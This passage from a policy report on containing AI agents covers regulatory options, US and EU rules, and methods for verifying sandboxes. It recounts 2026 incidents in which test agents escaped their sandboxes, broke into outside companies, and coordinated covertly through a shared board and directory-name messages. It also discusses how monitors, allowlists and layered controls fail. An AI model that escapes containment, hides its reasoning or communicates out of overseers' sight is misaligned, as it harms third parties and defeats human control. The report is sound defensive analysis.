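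Like those walls, a sandbox can look sound on inspection but have a flaw that appears only under pressure, as OpenAI's replacement server did after the known routes had failed. However, a tester can attack a sandbox before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody can expose a wall to 50 years of rain first. An outcome-based rule therefore suits containment better than it suited durability, provided that somebody carries out the attack.

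### When does each kind of rule fit?

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, say the choice depends on how much the regulated organisations resemble one another and how easily the government can measure the result. If organisations are alike, the regulator can find one good control and require it everywhere. If the result is easy to measure, the regulator can require it and let organisations choose the method. If organisations differ and the result is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer favour requiring each one to analyse its risks and plan controls.

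By these criteria, a closed cybersecurity test is a good candidate for a named control. The tests at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all needed a model, practice targets and a set of tools, and none needed the public internet. An outcome-based rule could also work, because a tester can attack the boundary to see whether it holds. Deployed agents that browse the web or handle company accounts vary far more, and their failures are harder to define, as the Medicare case showed, so a management-based rule may suit them better.

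There is some evidence that such rules can work. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied US states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Factories in those states cut their releases more than comparable factories elsewhere, by roughly 30%, although the effect did not seem to last beyond about six years. The comparison with AI agents is loose. Planning may show a factory that it can save money by using fewer chemicals, but a developer that isolates its agents gets no such saving. Bennear could also measure pollution in pounds, whereas only organisations that look for near escapes can see them.

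Schuett and colleagues would begin with high-level principles and make the rules more specific as good practice emerges. They would also have regulators watch closely how developers comply, and would urgently build up the regulators' capacity. They assume that the risks are changing quickly and that many safety practices are still immature. Close supervision is essential to the proposal, because without it the early years would look much like New Zealand in the 1990s.

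### The call for disconnection

On 13 October 2026, a group of AI and cybersecurity researchers published an open letter that proposed starting with a specific control. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatures at publication, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499 by 19 October. The signatories include the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

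dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately and should "initially default to air gapping", which means disconnecting the models from outside networks. An international body should then set standards for methods that allow more access. Organisations should have to report containment failures to that body, which would keep a record of them and eventually make them public.

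This reverses the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend, which is to begin with a principle and add detail. The letter would begin with a strict control and relax it as evidence accumulated. They may disagree partly because they consider different ranges of risk. Schuett and colleagues are writing about AI safety in general, where regulators often do not know which measure works, while the letter concerns one danger, for which a crude but effective measure already exists. The starting point also changes who bears the consequences of uncertainty. If an organisation must stay disconnected until it can show that a connection is safe, its own research slows down while it gathers the evidence, whereas if it may connect until somebody shows that the connection is dangerous, outsiders such as Hugging Face bear the risk.

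The incidents give the signatories a good case. InfoCom reports that Meta's test environment also failed, and its model Muse Spark breached an outside company after an error similar to Anthropic's. When several well-funded companies make much the same elementary mistake, it is hard to argue that each should be free to choose its own approach to that problem. A simple control also has fewer parts to get wrong, which matters because the National Law Review reports that the federal guidance tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

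However, disconnection is harder than it sounds. NDTV describes an air gap as a physical separation, while dpa-AFX also allows a "logical" one, which software enforces. OpenAI might have argued that its containers were already logically separated. A rule that excluded that arrangement would have to cover every service the agent can reach, including the package server and the machine that runs the model. Before the test began, the organisation would have to bring the model, the practice targets and copies of all necessary software inside the boundary. Even then, the agents could attack other machines inside it, as OpenAI's agents did.

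A larger difficulty is the scope of the recommendation, which covers deployment as well as testing. Many general-purpose models can now find and exploit software flaws, so the default, read literally, would take widely used products offline. The letter seems to anticipate this, since it describes disconnection as a starting point. According to InfoCom, it also says that for models that stay connected, the crucial question is how much they are allowed to do, given how poorly anyone can predict their behaviour. Requiring an air gap does not settle that question, which is about the permitted outcome.

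The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes a narrower position. It wants the law to require strict isolation for high-risk tests but otherwise stay flexible. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that long-established practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident. They want new laws to close gaps in existing ones so that AI companies cannot take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, repeat the criticism and add that because developers monitored their tests poorly, they discovered most of the incidents long after the fact.

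The EFF's approach bases isolation on the danger of the test or task, while the letter bases it on the model's capabilities. The EFF's approach would leave an ordinary writing assistant online even if the underlying model could attack a server. Someone would also have to classify each task correctly in advance. OpenAI would surely have classified ExploitGym as high-risk, but a search for figures on medicine spending would have looked harmless. The standard of "unreasonable" risk also has a weakness, because a company may not learn what it means until a court decides.

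*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more prescriptive approach for the United States. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards required at each level, much as the government does for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The proposal criticises the present system for letting developers decide which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. A common scale would give inspectors definite requirements to enforce, but the prescribed safeguards would still be prone to becoming outdated. The agencies would also have only six months to publish the levels and a plan for implementing them.

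### A hybrid rule

A regulator does not have to choose one form for everything. New Zealand's code, the payment-card standard and the pipeline directive's clause on authentication all combine a stated outcome with a listed control that counts as compliance, and all allow an alternative. A similar rule for AI agents could have these parts:

1. The agent must be unable to reach any system other than those named for its task, even if it tries.
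2. An organisation complies if it runs the agent in a disconnected environment that meets a published specification, and confirms this before each run.
3. An organisation may use another arrangement if it produces evidence, which an independent party has examined, that the arrangement meets the requirement in part 1 as reliably as the listed control would.

A small company can then follow the specification without hiring people who can attack a package server. A large developer can keep a connection if it is worth the cost of proving that it is safe. If the evidence for one configuration costs *C* and the connection saves *b* on each run, keeping the connection pays for itself only after more than *C*/*b* runs with that configuration. If the evidence costs $200,000 and the connection saves $500 a run, the developer needs more than 400 runs. Developers that change their systems every week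 would find the listed control cheaper.

Whether such a rule works depends partly on how much protection the listed control gives an organisation when something goes wrong. If following the specification were a complete defence, an organisation that noticed its agents exchanging messages through an approved server would have no legal reason to act. The rule could instead presume that an organisation using the control complies until it learns, or should have learned, that the control has failed. On the dates OpenAI has given, OpenAI would have lost this protection by late May, when an internal team saw forbidden internet access, well before the intrusion in July.

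Another question is what "as reliably" means. No connected system can match a perfect air gap, so a strict reading would rule out every alternative. But real air gaps have flaws too, because staff carry files in and out and sometimes plug in the wrong cable. A workable test would have an independent tester try to escape from both the air-gapped system and the alternative, with the same tools and time, using a model without its usual safety filters. The payment-card standard shows that whoever designs a control should not also test it. Even formally separate auditors can find it hard to stay independent. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a METR staff member told California senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the AI companies.

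The specification also needs regular revision. New Zealand's acceptable solution allowed untreated timber for years, and a builder who followed it had no reason to suspect a problem. The registry of containment failures that the scientists propose would help with revision. If an agent escaped through a listed control, the regulator could withdraw or amend that control's entry in the specification and warn everyone who relied on it, without rewriting the law.

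The table shows how the rule might apply to three kinds of agent. The wording is illustrative.

| Agent | Required result | Listed control | Evidence for an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent taking a cyberattack test | It cannot reach any system outside the test | A disconnected environment that contains the model, the targets and all the software | An independent attack on every service the agent can reach, with decoy systems outside the boundary |
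| Agent building software | It can obtain approved libraries and reach nothing else | A fixed copy of the libraries, loaded before the run, which the agent cannot alter | Tests showing that a live package server fetches only approved libraries and cannot carry messages |
| Agent searching the web | It does not bypass access controls or change anything on the sites it visits | None that is known to be sufficient | Repeated trials on decoy sites that refuse access, and a record of how quickly a monitor stops the agent |

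The last row shows the limit of the approach. An organisation could allow a web agent only to read pages on listed sites, but a request to read a page can carry confidential data in the address, and a badly built site may change something when it receives one. If the regulator declared those restrictions sufficient, it would repeat New Zealand's mistake with the timber. It can still state the required result for such agents, require the organisation to analyse how its agent might fail, and ask for demonstrations of particular abilities. For example, CalMatters reports that the expert panel that advised California's governor in November 2026 recommended that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

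## What do current rules and guidance ask for, and of whom?

The most detailed government advice on containing AI agents is voluntary and written for a few laboratories. The laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) mostly cover the same laboratories. They require plans and disclosures but specify little about how well an organisation must contain an agent. A business that rents an agent to process its invoices has only general advice, its contracts and, in Europe, a law whose strictest duties may never apply to it.

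### The American practices for frontier tests

NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices on 16 October 2026, three months after the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they are intended for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term federal agencies now use under an executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. OpenAI's test closely fits CISA's description because OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

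The practices cover five stages, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. The table groups the main recommendations by the kind of requirement each would become if a legislature made it binding. The descriptions of the recommendations come from National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Stage | Results to achieve | Named controls | Management duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1–2) | Agents have only the access their tasks need; staff can quickly block or stop an agent | Network allowlist and monitored gateway; single-use machines where possible | Assess risks before starting; hold drills; bring in outside auditors; get senior leaders' agreement |
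| Detect (3–4) | Agents cannot reach or interfere with monitors and logs | Monitoring of the model, harness, host and network; canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them | Define each agent's boundary and permitted actions; attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
| Respond (5–6) | Records are good enough to reconstruct what the agent did | Automatic shutdown of affected runs; cancelled credentials; a cross-check by a model from a different family | Write shutdown policies; have people verify key facts; look for the same failure in similar agents |
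| Recover (7) | The strengthened controls would have caught the incident | A rebuild from verified copies of the model, harness and containers | Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains |
| Report (8–10) | Affected parties and authorities learn what happened | None | Notify, share evidence with other responders, and publish details where appropriate |

The agencies soften some of the instructions in the middle column with phrases such as "where possible". Most of the results lack a measure. For example, an agent should have the access "necessary" for its task, and staff should be able to stop it "rapidly". An inspector could not fail an organisation on either point without first deciding which systems the task needs and how many seconds count as rapid. The recovery test is more precise, because a replay of the incident shows whether the repaired controls stop the agent's steps.

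Management duties make up much of the rest. The most demanding is that an organisation should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This makes identifiable people responsible for a decision that OpenAI's on-call staff made by default when they let the June run continue. However, the leaders' satisfaction is not evidence that the boundary holds, and the agencies set no level of risk above which leaders must refuse a run. The agencies also allow one assessment to cover several runs. This saves work when the runs are alike, but AISI's outdated decision on internet access shows the danger of relying on an old assessment.

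The practices would have helped most with the simplest failures in these incidents. An allowlist enforced at a gateway would have blocked the stray connections in Anthropic's tests, whatever the two companies had understood about the network. At OpenAI, automatic shutdown would have removed the choice to continue after the alert of 27 June, if the policy treated a scan of the research network as a trigger. The package server is a harder case because OpenAI would have put it on the allowlist. The agencies do tell organisations to test controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, but they say an AI system should attack the controls only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A laboratory that uses an AI system to test one boundary therefore needs a second, dependable boundary around the test.

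Some of the advice has no close equivalent in ordinary computer security. The agencies single out routes by which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or run a model unmonitored. Either could let the agent keep operating after its operator had shut down the original run. National Law Review also describes "training-safe recovery", which applies when an incident happens while a model is still being trained. If developers penalise every run in which the model wrote about breaking in, the model may learn to break in without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The agencies ask for a recovery procedure that neither rewards the original behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later.

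The document is expressly not legal guidance, but National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and expects its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. That would help define the "unreasonable risk" standard that the Electronic Frontier Foundation favours. But courts would also be using loosely worded advice as a test after the damage was done, and each side's experts would dispute the meaning of "rapidly".

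NIST plans to revise its general handbook on incident response. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other harmful behaviour. Separate guidance would cover autonomous agents. These documents too would be voluntary.

### Advice for organisations that use agents

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies were the Australian centre, CISA and NSA from the United States, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The British centre followed with interim advice of its own in August. National Law Review calls the October practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks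 of agents, but both the May and August advice came earlier.

The May guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses. It focuses less on agents that break out of a test than on agents that hold too many permissions in an ordinary office. In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the first day. A criminal then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can alter contracts and approve payments through it. The records look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful party to act for them.

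In another scenario, which involves no break-in, a company lets an agent write to files across its computers so that it can install updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not allowed to delete them. A network allowlist would not prevent this, because the agent never contacts a forbidden system. The failure is that somebody in the company gave the agent permission to delete logs.

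The recommendations again mix named controls, results and management duties, with a larger share of named controls than the October practices. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and a system should refuse any agent missing from a central register. Connections between agents and services should use a protocol in which both sides prove who they are. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools. The results include that an agent cleared for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself, and that agents cannot override their safety constraints. The management duties include modelling likely threats, widening an agent's access in stages, and stating in company policy who owns the risk.

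The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But it also notes that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure, and it recommends human approval, on top of agreement among several agents, for high-stakes actions. It does not reconcile these positions. A cautious reader could conclude that no agent should have access to a payment system. A business that already has such an agent will find a long list of controls in the later pages, but no minimum set that would be enough. Much of the list also assumes a security team. If the list were law, it would burden a small firm more than the hybrid rule's listed control, which only has to describe one acceptable arrangement.

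### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on frontier AI to take effect. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, and Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier developers.

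The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models on which agents run, and for complete AI systems. The duties for models are heavier when a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The duties for systems depend on what the system is used for. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit, running critical infrastructure and serving as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

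| Rule | Whom it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the large ones | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Companies that supply the models in the EU | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| EU duties for listed high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of the systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
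| EU duties for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers of the systems | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 through an amending law known as the digital omnibus. One argument for delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were not ready. Rules that require a result often have this problem, because without a standard a company does not know what evidence will satisfy an inspector. The duties on model suppliers remain in force, while those on systems built from the models start sixteen months or a year later than planned.

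SB 53 is mainly a management-based law. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. This requirement applies to the kind of activity in which OpenAI's agents escaped. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer could reasonably decide that an agent stealing a few login tokens falls far below that threshold, and then write a framework that doesn't specifically address package servers.

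The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives suppliers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's underlying duties are binding. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control and offensive cyber capability, and asks them to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. As in California, the company sets that level itself, but in Europe a regulator can ask to see the reasoning and challenge it.

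All of these laws decide whom they cover by who trained or supplied a model, or by what a system is for, so they can easily miss evaluators. Irregular supplied the test environments in both the Anthropic and the Google incidents, but a company that only tests models does not train them using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 puts the responsibility on Anthropic and leaves it to manage Irregular by contract. The October practices address organisations that evaluate agents, and the agencies ask developers to share lessons with evaluation and infrastructure companies, but none of this is binding on Irregular.

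### When three companies share one agent

Frontier tests usually involve a developer and perhaps one partner. More parties share the work on a commercial agent. Suppose a retailer rents an invoice-processing agent from a software platform, which runs it on a frontier developer's model. The developer controls the model's training and any output filters. The platform writes the harness, chooses the tools and runs the sandbox. The retailer gives the agent access to its accounting system and decides which tasks it does.

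Stopping such an agent may take all three. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May thought isolating one machine might not be enough, because an agent can act through many connected services. The platform can end the run, but if the agent has already created a second access token in the accounting system, that token still works. Only the retailer can cancel it, and somebody must first tell the retailer that there is a reason to. TechRadar notes that the October practices call for a laboratory to revoke the credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves the rest to whoever issued them.

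Information about an agent's actions is also split between the vendor and the customer. TechRadar observes that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the step-by-step record of what the agent did, while the customer's own systems record what changed. For example, the vendor might see a successful instruction to update a supplier's details without knowing that the new bank account belongs to a thief, while the retailer using the agent sees the altered account but cannot tell whether an employee, the agent or an intruder changed it.

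The May guidance divides its advice by audience without settling who must do what. Its part on design is mainly for developers, its part on testing is for developers and vendors, and its parts on deploying and operating agents are for vendors and operators. In one of its scenarios, a company adds an outside supplier's scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. The system checks permissions only once, at start-up, and relies on that result afterwards. After a criminal takes over the component, the agent carries out account changes that should have needed fresh approval, and the criminal moves on to neighbouring agents that handle refunds. The vendor could have built the system to check each request, and the operator could have reviewed the component and kept the refund agents separate. Under the guidance, each can blame the other,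 because it tells organisations to define legal accountability in their policies but doesn't propose how.

Contracts are the usual answer. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, and National Law Review advises companies to review their terms on notice, cooperation and compensation. A bank can negotiate such terms, but the retailer in the example will probably accept the platform's standard ones, and the platform will have accepted the developer's. Contracts also don't protect outsiders. TechRadar notes that none of the organisations harmed in the 2026 incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time, and most had no agreement with the laboratory involved that could have required precautions.

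The October practices do not include identity among the layers to monitor, but they do cover least privilege and revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov reports that they refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. TechRadar's broader complaint is that the guidance is written for a handful of laboratories, while tens of thousands of businesses use what those laboratories build. Prompt injection is a likely source of trouble for those businesses, but the October definition of a control incident excludes it.

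European law goes further in assigning roles. The model's supplier must give technical documentation to companies that build on it. The platform, which sells the agent under its own name, is the "provider" of the AI system, and the retailer is its "deployer". If the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, design it so that people can oversee it, and agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs.

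An invoice agent, however, is not on the high-risk list, so the platform and the retailer owe each other none of this, now or after December 2027. If the retailer's staff start using the same agent to rank job applicants, that change of purpose makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, although it cannot see inside the harness. If the retailer built its own invoice agent on the developer's model, it would also become a provider, though usually of a system that is not high-risk. It would not normally take on the duties of the model's supplier. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original.

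### Does the AI Act suffice for agents?

The European Commission maintains that the AI Act covers agents, and the text supports this. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, a definition that agents plainly meet. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The code of practice mentions agents by name in its examples of safety measures. The duties on model suppliers apply whatever product the model ends up in, so the Commission can also argue that they cover the risky part of every agent at its source.

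Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet (2025), in *Ahead of the Curve*, a study for the think tank The Future Society, agree that the Act applies to agents, although its drafters did not have agents in mind. They are concerned about how the duties would work along the chain. They want model suppliers to build the basic safety tools, system providers to adapt those tools to the setting, and deployers to apply them in use. They criticise the Act's implementation more than its scope, and the Commission could address much of their criticism with guidance.

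The Act's wording also causes problems. It sorts systems by their intended purpose, which works for a product that only scores loan applications, but a general agent picks its tools and intermediate steps as it goes. If an employee asks it to "sort out the vacancy in the warehouse", it may rank the applicants even though nobody decided to use it for a high-risk purpose. The retailer's duties would then depend on whether that request changed the system's intended purpose. A similar question arises when an agent gains a new tool after its provider has assessed the agent. The Act requires a fresh assessment after a substantial modification that the provider did not plan for, but a provider could describe the original plan so broadly that almost any tool fits.

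The Act's cybersecurity duties are also poorly suited to containment, because they protect AI systems from attackers. High-risk systems must resist outsiders who try to alter how they behave, and suppliers of the most capable models must protect those models and the machines that hold them. In the 2026 incidents, the AI system was the attacker, and Hugging Face and the Australian government needed protection from it. The duty to reduce systemic risk can cover such cases, but it concerns large-scale harm, and the theft of a single company's database may not qualify.

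It is also unclear whether the Act covers tests before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market, unless the test happens in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to run ExploitGym in a closed environment, so it could argue that the exclusion applied even though the agents got out. The opposing argument is that suppliers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk over the model's whole life, and the code of practice counts development as part of that life. A company that has signed the code would find it harder to rely on the exclusion than one that has not, because signatories promise to assess their models during training.

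On balance, the Commission is right that agents fall within the Act, but the Act does not require anyone to contain most business agents. The Commission can narrow some of the gaps without new legislation, for instance by explaining when a new tool counts as a substantial modification. It can add to the high-risk list only in fields the list already covers, such as employment and education. The EU's legislators would have to amend the Act again to cover an agent that pays invoices or searches government websites.

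## What would it take to verify that an agent is contained?

An organisation that wants to keep its agent connected has to show that the agent cannot escape, and current laws and guidance include little on how to do that. It can run tests, prove mathematically that the harness contains the agent, or remove the connection altogether. Almost every organisation will need tests, but passing them is weaker evidence of containment than it seems.

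### Six steps

Raftari describes a cycle in which the organisation anticipates the risks, constrains the agent, verifies the constraints, watches the run and intervenes if necessary, and decides from the results whether to authorise more runs. Each stage has to produce the evidence needed to authorise the next. Raftari derived this framework from the incidents of 2026, and nobody has yet tested it in practice. The steps below apply the same idea to the boundary alone, using the coding agent with the package mirror as an example.

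Verification starts with a claim that a test could prove false. "The agent has no internet access" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether access includes domain-name lookups or requests that the mirror makes on the agent's behalf. A better claim would be: "For the next 12 hours, an agent that controls everything inside the container and holds this run's credentials cannot cause data to reach any machine except the model server, the test server and the mirror." This wording assumes that the agent has already defeated every control within its reach, and "cause data to reach" covers forwarded requests. Raftari would put the claim in an authorisation record with the model version, tools, network routes, computing budget and stop conditions.

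Next, the team lists every route out. A network diagram shows which machines the container can contact but not what those machines will do on request, so the team has to trace each service's onward connections, such as the mirror's link to the public library site. Raftari recommends mapping combinations this way because controls that look acceptable individually can still leave a path out.

The list should also include anything that one run can write and another can read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorized shared message board. According to Raftari, after OpenAI rebuilt the package server, the agents recreated the board by encoding messages in directory names. The team can stop tracing a route only when the route reaches a service that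 the agent cannot influence or that cannot pass anything on.

The team then tests which routes are open from inside the container, using the agent's own credentials. A probe might try to contact outside addresses over several protocols, and look up a unique name in a domain that the team controls. The team should also check the receiving end, because a request can time out inside the container after its data has left. To confirm that the probe works, the team can open a route on purpose and see whether the probe detects it. Before a cybersecurity exercise, the team should check whether any fictional target shares its name with a real organisation, as happened in both the Anthropic and Google tests. Domain endings such as ".test" avoid this problem because no real organisation can register them.

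Connectivity checks find routes that are already open, so testing whether an agent could open another means attacking the boundary. Raftari proposes giving this job to a separate agent in a testbed where decoy sites replace the internet. In one version, the network is sealed but contains planted weaknesses that the agent would have to combine to escape. In another, the agent is told it is offline but can reach a decoy network, which reproduces the conditions of Anthropic's tests. A well-behaved agent would notice the contradiction and stop, but Raftari does not accept this as proof of containment, because harmful effects have to stay within bounds even if the model keeps searching for a way out. The attacking agent therefore needs at least the tools, time and computing budget of the real one, and some of its tasks should be impossible, since such tasks encourage agents to probe the boundary.

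Planted weaknesses also show how good the tester is. If the team plants ten and the tester finds six, the tester probably misses about 40% of weaknesses of that difficulty. If the tester also finds three that nobody planted, the system probably had about five real weaknesses (3 ÷ 0.6), and about two are still undiscovered. This estimate is too low if real weaknesses are harder to find than planted ones.

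A boundary can change during a run, such as when a colleague edits a firewall rule or the mirror's supplier installs an update. The team can repeat the probes from a second container that has the same network rules but is out of the agent's reach. With hourly probes, an opening can go unnoticed for up to an hour. Software can compare the network settings with the approved version every few seconds, but it will miss a flaw that leaves the settings unchanged. Under Raftari's scheme, a run may continue only while the claimed boundary remains valid, so a missing check should stop the run, as a failed one does. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a run if the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

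Finally, the team verifies the boundary again after any relevant change. A new model counts as a change even if the network stays the same, because it may find flaws that its predecessor missed. Repeating the whole attack after every minor edit would be wasteful, but the connectivity probes take so little effort that the team can run them each time. After an incident, the team should replay the known exploit and then try new attacks on the repaired system. OpenAI's replacement package server would have passed the replay, but agents soon found another way through it.

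| Step | Evidence it leaves | Result that should stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim | A signed record of the boundary, model version, credentials and duration | Nobody can describe an observation that would prove the claim false |
| List the routes | A map of every service the agent can influence, with a named owner for each | Nobody knows a service's onward connections |
| Measure connectivity | Timed results from both sides of the boundary, with a copy of the settings | A probe gets out, or misses a route that the team opened on purpose |
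| Attack the boundary | Transcripts, the tools and hours used, and the share of planted weaknesses found | The tester escapes, or finds few of the planted weaknesses |
| Check during the run | A dated series of probe results and comparisons of settings | A check fails or does not arrive |
| Verify after a change or incident | New results for the changed system, and the cause of any incident | The new tests cover only the exploit that the team already knew about |

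### How much does a clean record prove?

*Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its sandbox so far, despite extensive testing. The strength of such evidence depends on the number of trials.

Suppose that each run has the same probability *p* of an escape and that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all stay clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

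*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean trials, the bound on the escape rate is just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, an organisation should expect 100 escapes in 10,000 runs. To show that it should expect less than one escape in its next *N* runs, it needs about 3*N* clean trials.

Such trials can also be long. The runs in which Claude broke into real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 300 trials of similar length would take 3,000 to 10,200 hours of agent time. Shorter trials would not reveal what an agent tries in its thirtieth hour. The rule also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

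Anthropic's review shows how hard it is to calculate a meaningful rate even from a very large record. The four incidents took place in seven runs, but one of those runs was not among the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed, so only six count toward the rate. That gives about 1 in 23,500 runs, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 12,000. If the review had found no incidents, the upper bound would have been about 1 in 47,000.

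These figures look far better than the 1% that 300 clean trials can establish, but they do not measure containment because they count only break-ins. A run in which the agent only opened a public web page would also disprove the claim that it could reach nothing outside.

The six runs were also clustered, with four coming from the same exercise. Even if Anthropic had run that exercise 1,000 times, it would have produced four intrusions where a rate of 1 in 23,500 predicts 0.04. The choice of denominator matters just as much. Dividing the seven runs by the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search gives about 1 in 69 million, although the first pass flagged only about 2% of those transcripts for signs of internet access.

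A deeper problem than clustering is that an agent searching for gaps breaks the assumption that runs are independent. If the environment has a flaw, every run faces it, and the runs differ only in whether the agent finds it. Suppose one run in 1,000 would discover a flaw in the mirror. There is a 74% chance that 300 trials would all miss it, and a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 real runs would then find it. About one of those real runs should escape if they are isolated, but if agents can leave notes for one another, every later run may escape as well.

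Trials that share a writable server may amount to a single trial, and one clean trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the escape rate, which is almost no information. Testers can restore some independence by giving each trial a fresh container, new credentials and no shared storage, but the results still won't apply to a more capable model or a longer search. Reporting the testers' effort is therefore more useful than reporting a rate. For example, a team might report that a tester with a named model and the full set of tools found no way out in 2,000 hours, and found eight of ten planted weaknesses. Readers can compare that effort with what the real agent will have.

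### Layers that share a weakness

Since no single control is certain to hold, organisations use several. CrowdStrike describes seven "independent control layers". Raftari proposes five:

1. a machine-readable statement of the task's limits, with a safe way for the agent to give up
2. only the tools and credentials that the task needs
3. containment enforced from outside the agent's environment
4. monitoring
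5. response

How much protection the layers give depends on whether they really are independent.

Suppose three layers each fail once in 100 runs. If they fail independently, and any one working layer stops the agent, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of runs, or once in a million. Testing the layers separately also appears to require far fewer trials. A team could support the one-in-a-million figure with 300 clean trials of each layer, or 900 in total, whereas testing the whole system directly would take about three million.

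Now suppose that all three layers depend on one administrator credential, which an agent obtains once in 200 runs and can use to switch every layer off. The rate of total failure becomes:

1/200 + (199/200 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 200

This failure rate is 5,000 times what the team had calculated. Making each layer ten times more reliable would barely change it, but halving the rate at which the credential leaks would halve the failure rate. The 900 separate trials could easily miss the problem, because a layer that fails once in 200 runs still meets a limit of once in 100. The team would need about 600 trials of the whole system without a total failure to show that such failures are rarer than 1 in 200.

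Raftari's framework gives six areas (scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response) a score between 0 and 1 and offers two ways to combine the scores. The cautious one takes the minimum, because one very weak layer can determine the result. The other multiplies the scores, on the assumption that failures are roughly independent. If a score of 0.99 means that a layer holds in 99 runs out of 100, the methods give very different answers for three layers:

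| Calculation | What it assumes | Rate of failure |
|---|---|---|
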